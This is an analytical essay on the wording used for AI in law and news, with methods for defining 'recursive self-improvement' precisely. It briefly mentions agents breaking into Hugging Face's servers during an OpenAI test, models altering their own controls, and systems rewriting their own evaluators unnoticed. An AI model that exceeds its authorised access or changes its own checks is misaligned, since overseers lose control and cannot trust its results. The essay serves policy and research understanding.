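Some critics worry about how laws describe AI. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that a phrase such as "AI makes a decision" obscures who chose the data, the objective and the threshold for acting on the output. It recommends keeping "decide" for people and institutions, and using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software. It says a law should name the contractor that uses a face-matching program and state how accurate the program must be, rather than say that "AI verifies identity".

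This is good advice for most software that governments buy, because officials who follow it know whom to question and what to test. The evidence that wording itself weakens accountability is limited. Brookings mostly cites research on people who trust machines with human-like voices and personalities, rather than cases in which a court excused a company because of how its software was described. The experiment on Dr. A.I. found only tentative signs that describing the software as the one acting protects the company.

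The risk is probably greatest where liability depends on fault. Amodei wants AI companies to be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a company could argue that an autonomous agent did something nobody could have foreseen, and this defence becomes more plausible when the agent is made to sound more independent. An account of the break-in at Hugging Face that mentioned only what the agents did would have left out OpenAI's decision to run the tests without many of its usual safeguards.

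A law can recognise that an agent acted without instructions and still hold its developer responsible. Many legal systems treat dogs this way. An owner may have to pay for a bite they didn't order, and the law doesn't have to treat the dog as a tool. Khanna's bill combines the two approaches. It covers models that change their own controls and includes criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards.

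Brookings understates what AI systems do when it describes them as producing "the next most likely output" and never choosing objectives. Agents now choose intermediate goals, and a law written only in terms of scoring and ranking might not cover an agent that spends a week designing experiments. A bill can be specific about what AI does and still place the duty on a named kind of company, as SB 27 does.

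The opposite worry is that people who dismiss this language as hype will prepare too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, but the public and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

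Todd tested forecasts of AI progress in general, so company leaders may be less reliable about RSI. Even so, assuming AI progress would take longer than companies predicted would have been much more accurate over that period than ignoring their predictions.

Delay is risky because legislation takes time. SB 27's main rules would begin on 1 April 2027, which Lifland and colleagues call very fast for a law. One of them thinks a superhuman AI researcher has an even chance of arriving by May 2027. If that is right, a legislature that waited for recursive self-improvement to become undeniable would start work after the rules were needed. SB 27's rules would slow useful research for little benefit if the forecast is ten years too early, though a later legislature could relax them.

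Support for AI regulation does not seem to depend on terms like "recursive self-improvement". 凤凰网科技 reports that in Anthropic's survey of late 2025, months before that term spread on social media, 71% of Americans wanted AI regulated and only 15% trusted AI companies to control what they had built.

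## Methods for making the terms precise

Lawmakers who restrict "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) need a definition that companies and regulators will apply in the same way. Newspaper readers need less precision, but a headline should at least let them distinguish a chatbot revising its own draft from a machine designing its successor. Researchers, forecasters, linguists and philosophers have developed several methods for making such terms precise. Some sort systems into categories or define milestones by their effect on output. Others replace loaded words, or ban a disputed word to see what people still disagree about.

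### Sorting systems by what changes and who checks

J3016, the standard for automated driving, sorts systems by how much of the driving the person still does. Chen and colleagues sort research on self-improvement in a similar way, using a grid with four columns and three rows. The columns show what a system improves: its behaviour while in use, including its harness and memory (393 papers), the model through training (340), the evaluator (318), or AI research itself (139). The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety.

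The rows show who validates a change. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person reviews every change, as in ordinary AI-assisted coding. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, software judges each change, for example by running tests, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system proposes, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. The table applies these definitions to three systems.

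| System | What it improves | Who validates the change |
|---|---|---|
| STaR, which trains a model on those of its own worked solutions that reach the right answer | The model, through training | An answer key, with people auditing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own program code | The harness | Benchmark scores, with people auditing |
| The Claude agents in Anthropic's 800-hour safety experiment | AI research | A scoring rubric that people wrote, with people auditing |

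All three fall in the human-on-the-loop row, along with most of the papers in the survey. The closed-loop row is nearly empty. Chen and colleagues think its most consequential cell is the one for a system that rewrites its own evaluator, because it could change what counts as "better" without anyone noticing.

The grid is useful for comparing research papers, but its middle row covers very different amounts of oversight. An auditor who reads the log of every experiment and one who glances at the final score are both "on the loop". The grid also records who checks a change against the current standard, but not whether that standard is still sensible. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that they can see only the work AI companies choose to publish. One person made and corrected the classifications, but the full list is public, so others can dispute them.

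The columns have a problem too, because the first one combines what changes with when it changes. By Chen and colleagues' definitions, the Darwin Gödel Machine belongs in that column because it edits its harness. But *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as an offline method, because it searches for better versions of its code before anyone uses the result. Their scheme avoids the problem by describing each method along nine separate dimensions, including what the method modifies, who forms the change, how new versions descend from old ones, and which changes it keeps. This is more accurate, but nine dimensions are too many for a news story.

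#### Whether the ability to improve has improved

In a 2015 paper, Roman Yampolskiy required recursive self-improvement (RSI) to make a system "better at getting better". He also divided self-changing systems into three levels, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang summarise in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026). At level 1, a program alters its own code without necessarily improving, like a computer virus that changes its appearance to avoid detection. At level 2, "weak RSI", it gets better at its task by a fixed method, and the gains eventually shrink. At level 3, "strong RSI", the method of improvement gets better too. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all current systems at level 2 and think no deployed system has convincingly reached level 3.

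Some simple notation helps to show where the line falls. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Vision in the Era of Agents*, a survey of agents that work with images, write *A* for the agent, *E* for its experience and *U* for the updater, meaning whatever turns experience into changes. Slightly simplified, their two upper levels are:

- Level 2: *A*ₖ₊₁ = *U*₀(*A*ₖ, *E*ₖ)
- Level 3: *A*ₖ₊₁ = *U*ₖ(*A*ₖ, *E*ₖ)

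A level 2 system uses the same updater, *U*₀, in every round, while a level 3 system uses one that has changed since the previous round. Suppose an agent keeps a file of useful tips, and a fixed script decides after each task which ones to keep. Even if the file kept improving, the agent would stay at level 2. It would reach level 3 if it also revised the script and used the new version in the next round. By this standard, Chen, Ge and colleagues find that several methods described as RSI are only level 2.

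However, their level 3 requires only a revised updater, whereas Yampolskiy's requires a better one. An agent whose new script threw away good tips would therefore qualify under their scale but not under Yampolskiy's. Zhou and colleagues require less, counting any system that modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version for later tasks and further changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets Zhou and colleagues' definition. It also seems to reach level 3 on the scale for image agents, because earlier edits produced the agent that makes each new one. Zhang and colleagues, however, leave level 3 empty and stress that the machine still depends on benchmarks and criteria designed by people. A claim that a system has reached "level 3" is therefore incomplete unless the writer names the scale and says what the system includes. If it includes a whole company and its staff, the claim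 could also describe ordinary firms, which have long improved their own ability to improve.

### Imagining the people or the AIs gone

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen to output if the people or the AIs disappeared, a test that avoids the word "self". In Cotra's farming example, farms without modern machinery would probably lose well over 90% of their yield. Without people they would lose all of it, because the tractors would sit idle. The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive.

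Cotra names three milestones. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when AIs could make some progress there without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the people, or equivalently, when AIs alone would achieve more than people alone. It reaches *supremacy* when the field would do better without people. AI reached supremacy in chess long ago, and a human partner no longer helps a chess program.

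Cotra had earlier defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point where firing a leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. That threshold would be somewhat beyond parity. The table gives invented figures for a laboratory that makes 100 units of progress a year when people and AIs work together.

| Progress with people only | Progress with AIs only | Highest milestone reached |
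|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | None |
| 50 | 5 | Adequacy |
| 30 | 40 | Parity |
| 20 | 80 | Full automation, by the 25% threshold |
| 10 | 105 | Supremacy |

The first row may be close to Anthropic's position. METR judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the speed-up. If the old pace was 50 and the new pace is 100, AI accounted for 40 of the extra 50, so people alone would manage about 60. If AI accounted for less than half of the extra, as Tadepalli argues, people alone would manage more than 75. The zero comes from Cotra's judgement that a company run entirely by agents would get catastrophically stuck and stop making progress within weeks.

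Cotra would not have been very surprised to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. The first adequate AIs would be so much worse than a mixed team of humans and AIs that no company would hand its research over to them, so the milestone could pass unnoticed. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within a year of that.

These milestones are precise enough to forecast but difficult to measure, because no company will fire its researchers to run the test. The result would also depend on how long the test lasted. Agents might continue existing experiments well for a week and then run out of sensible ideas. People who suddenly lost their AI tools would probably do worse in the first month than in the twelfth, especially engineers who had stopped writing code themselves. A company could run a smaller version of the test by leaving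 one research project entirely to agents for a few months and another entirely to people.

The milestones also measure productivity, not how much control people have. A company past the supremacy milestone might still keep people in charge for safety reasons and accept slower progress, in which case "AI builds itself" would poorly describe how it worked.

Cotra applies the same three milestones to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else that AI needs to run. This helps because "builds" could refer to research or production. An AI that did all the research for its successor would still rely on people to make the hardware, so a literal reading of "AI builds itself" requires at least adequacy in both.

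### Replacing the words

For the experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou and colleagues wrote two rules for editing articles into plain and human-like versions. The first is to replace verbs strongly associated with people, so "the model thinks about the problem" becomes "the model processes the problem". The second is to present the AI as something people use. A sentence counts as plain only if it follows both rules. "AI is crafting content" therefore becomes "AI is being used to produce content", because "AI is producing content" breaks the second rule and "AI is being used to craft content" breaks the first.

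Software can apply the rules fairly reliably. When a language model marked human-like phrases in 100 short texts by the participants, human checkers confirmed 94% of its marks. The model also found 92% of the phrases the checkers had marked themselves.

The second rule improves "AI builds itself" more than the first. "AI generates its own code" has a less human verb but still leaves out the engineers. "Anthropic uses Claude to write code for its next models" puts them back. Hou and colleagues' own example, "AI is being used", still leaves out who is using it. Brookings argues that responsibility is clearer when a text names the company that deployed a model, so an editor should name the company or person and not just restructure the sentence.

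#### A replacement vocabulary

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender went further in a February 2026 article in the journal First Monday, proposing substitutes for many common terms. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, summarises their eight categories of human-like wording, which include verbs of thinking, feeling and communicating, job titles such as "tutor", and biological metaphors. The table gives some of the proposed substitutes.

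| Usual wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Speech recognition | Automatic transcription |
| Chatbots are good at … | Chatbots are good for … |
| Answer | Output |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| The model consumes data | Data is used in setting model weights |

The phrase "good at" suggests that a model has skills. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) prefer to discuss who is using a model and for what purpose instead. They accept that the new wording may feel awkward at first, but expect it to become normal if enough people keep using it.

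Some of the replacements are clear improvements. "Automatic transcription" describes what the software produces, which "speech recognition" does not, and "the students used ChatGPT" shows who chose to use it. "Probabilistic automation" is much less informative, because it applies equally to a spam filter and to agents that designed 800 hours of experiments. A reader told that "a probabilistic automation system entered Hugging Face's servers" would probably not guess that hundreds of agents had divided up the work and recruited one another.

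Asking what people use a system *for* also works badly when the system does something nobody wanted. Readers need to know that OpenAI was using its agents to run a security test, but that description leaves out the break-in.

In a later guide, published in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in June 2026, Bender and Inie suggest "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" as a substitute for "AI agent". Their phrase replaces a flattering implication with an unflattering one, and "unverified" would be false for an agent whose output had passed a proof checker.

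Supporters of rewording can reply that plain language still lets people report impressive results. Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of Useful AI*, an essay sympathetic to Bender's criticisms, urges critics not to deny what many users can see for themselves. It says current products can write code to solve a problem and keep rewriting it until it works. That description implies nothing about minds and doesn't belittle the software. Inie, Zukerman and Bender argue that better terms make a paper's claims clearer and more realistic.

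I find this reply convincing for descriptions of what a system did, and much less so for "probabilistic automation" as a general name.

A sentence such as "the agents closed 97% of the gap between the two models" reports a strong result without attributing thoughts to the agents. A general name has to cover every system, so it can't describe what any particular one does.

No vocabulary can be completely neutral. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* that all language is fundamentally human. Even "computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations.

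#### Advice for researchers and journalists

LaCroix and colleagues, who coined "glosslighting", ask researchers to prefer precise, literal descriptions, especially in work the public is likely to read. They think journalists share this duty, even if the result is less exciting. Their paper ends with a "translation manual" for conversations with reporters and policymakers, which they offer as an aid, not a fixed glossary.

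Some of the manual's entries are helpful. It translates "agent" as a "model wrapped in a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy", so an engineer knows exactly what to look for. But translating "honesty" as "reliability under specific benchmarks" loses an important distinction. A model can be unreliable because it lacks information or because training has rewarded it for misleading people, and those faults need different remedies. The manual also translates "superintelligence" as a "speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory", which takes a position in a debate and would become false if somebody built such a system.

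The Associated Press added advice on AI to its stylebook in 2023, telling journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics and not to use gendered pronouns for them. An editor following this advice would remove "AI thinks" and "she replied" but might leave "AI builds itself", because that phrase doesn't mention thoughts or feelings. To catch it, a newsroom would need another rule about naming the people involved.

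### Banning the disputed word

Some arguments about AI are about the meaning of a word. The philosopher David Chalmers's 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes* describes a way to detect them, using a puzzle from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side, facing him. Two people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel.

Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed expression, here "goes round", and have both people restate their claims without it. One says the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel. The other says he is never beside it or behind it. Each accepts what the other has said, so they disagree only about how to use the expression. If they still disagreed about part of what they had been arguing about, the dispute would not be merely verbal.

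The same test works on "RSI has begun". Suppose two people have read the evidence from Anthropic, and one says RSI has begun while the other denies it. The table lists claims they might make if they could not use the terms "RSI" or "recursive self-improvement".

| Claim without the disputed term | Do they still disagree? |
|---|---|
| AI does a large share of the work of producing better AI | Probably not |
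| No AI has designed and developed its successor without people | Probably not |
| AI is the main reason Anthropic's models are improving faster | Possibly, since METR and Tadepalli weigh the evidence differently |
| Each speed-up is helping to cause the next one | Possibly, since nobody has published clear evidence |

If they disagree only about whether the first claim is enough to count as RSI, no measurement will settle the question, and they can stop arguing. If they disagree about either of the last two claims, they need better data, which a shared definition of RSI would not provide.

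Cotra took a similar approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The policy writer Dean Ball had described Claude Opus 4.5 as more or less AGI, at least by the standard OpenAI uses, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra rejected the claim but argued that people should set clearer milestones regardless. If someone predicted parity in AI research and was wrong, everyone would recognise the error, whatever AGI means.

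When people ban a word, they may also dispute the words that replace it. For instance, they might disagree about whether an engineer's approval of a new model counts as human involvement if the engineer doesn't understand the model. They can ban "involvement" and try again, but they may eventually run out of simpler words. The method also assumes that both sides want to be understood, but a company that benefits from an ambiguous term may prefer to keep it.

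Lawmakers often can't drop the term. If California passes AB 1, a company's duty to report will depend partly on what the law means by "recursive self-improvement". Here it makes more sense to keep the term and improve its definition. LaCroix and colleagues point to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who called this "explication" and thought a good scientific definition should be similar to the original concept, exact, fruitful and simple.

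These aims can conflict. Anthropic's definition of RSI, an AI that designs and develops its successor with no human help, is simple and fairly exact, but it is less similar to the original idea because it doesn't require the successor to be better at improving AI. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication just changes the subject. That is a real danger with a term like RSI, since a legislature might think it had regulated a runaway process when it had only regulated whether humans work on the successor.

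### Five questions for "AI is now building itself"

A writer can combine these methods by dropping "building itself" and answering five questions instead: what changes, who proposes the change, who checks it, whether it lasts, and whether the next round is faster. The first four follow a single round of improvement. Zhou and colleagues write such a round roughly as

new system = *R*(old system, *F*(*P*(old system)))

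where *P* proposes a changed version, *F* adds feedback on it, and *R* decides what to keep. The fifth question compares one round with the next, which is where Yampolskiy drew the line for strong RSI.

| Question | Claude at Anthropic | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The company's code and, through it, the next model; the Claude doing the work keeps the same weights | The agent's own program code; the model's weights stay fixed |
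| Who proposes the change? | People choose most goals; Claude proposes much of the code and many experiments | The agent, guided by a diagnosis of its earlier attempts |
| Who checks it? | Tests, an automated Claude reviewer and engineers; people decide on release | Benchmark tests that people chose |
| Does it last? | Yes, in the codebase and the next model | Yes, in an archive from which later versions branch |
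| Is the next round faster? | Progress has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but AI's share of the credit is disputed | Higher scores alone don't show this |

A journalist could use the middle column to rewrite the sentence:

> Anthropic's Claude models write most of the code the company uses to develop their successors. People still choose most of the goals and decide which models to release. On tasks that software can score, the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, and AI's help is probably one of the reasons.

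This is about ten times as long as the original, so it belongs in the first paragraph, not the headline. "Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still set the goals" would fit in a headline. It covers only two of the questions, but those are the two on which "AI is now building itself" is most likely to mislead people. It also doesn't understate Claude's contribution, as "Anthropic's engineers use AI tools" would.

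To answer "who checks it", the writer should name the kind of evaluator, because "the AI checked its own work" could mean that a formal proof checker verified the work or that the model gave its unaided opinion. Chen and colleagues rank the first as the strongest kind of evaluator and the second as the weakest, and find that systems with stronger evaluators tend to improve more.

"Faster" is ambiguous too, because shorter rounds may bring smaller gains. A writer should therefore give the rate of progress over a fixed period and the tasks used to measure it.

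### Whether the methods improve understanding

Nobody seems to have shown that any of these methods helps ordinary readers understand AI better. Researchers have tested only rewording in any depth, and they mostly measured opinions and trust. Hou and colleagues found that plain wording made little difference to participants' views of AI, but they didn't ask participants how much of the work humans still do.

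In their study, the plain version of the articles on language models may have been slightly harder to follow than the human-like one. The researchers excluded people who answered fewer than seven of nine questions about the articles correctly. Of the 200 people assigned to each version, 162 readers of the plain one remained in the final sample, compared with 175 readers of the human-like one. But chance could easily produce a gap of this size, and some people may have been excluded for having studied computing. For the articles on recommendation systems, almost equal numbers of readers remained for the two versions (191 and 190).

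Pauketat and colleagues' experiments with an invented assistant, Corion, provide the best indirect support for the five questions. Readers inferred much less from Corion's autonomy when the text stated whether it had feelings. Stating who sets the goals and who checks the results might similarly stop readers from guessing, but nobody has tested this.

Classifications and milestones have so far mainly helped specialists, and the history of J3016 suggests that this limits how much they help everyone else. The standard was already four years old when the IIHS survey found that many American drivers misjudged "Autopilot".
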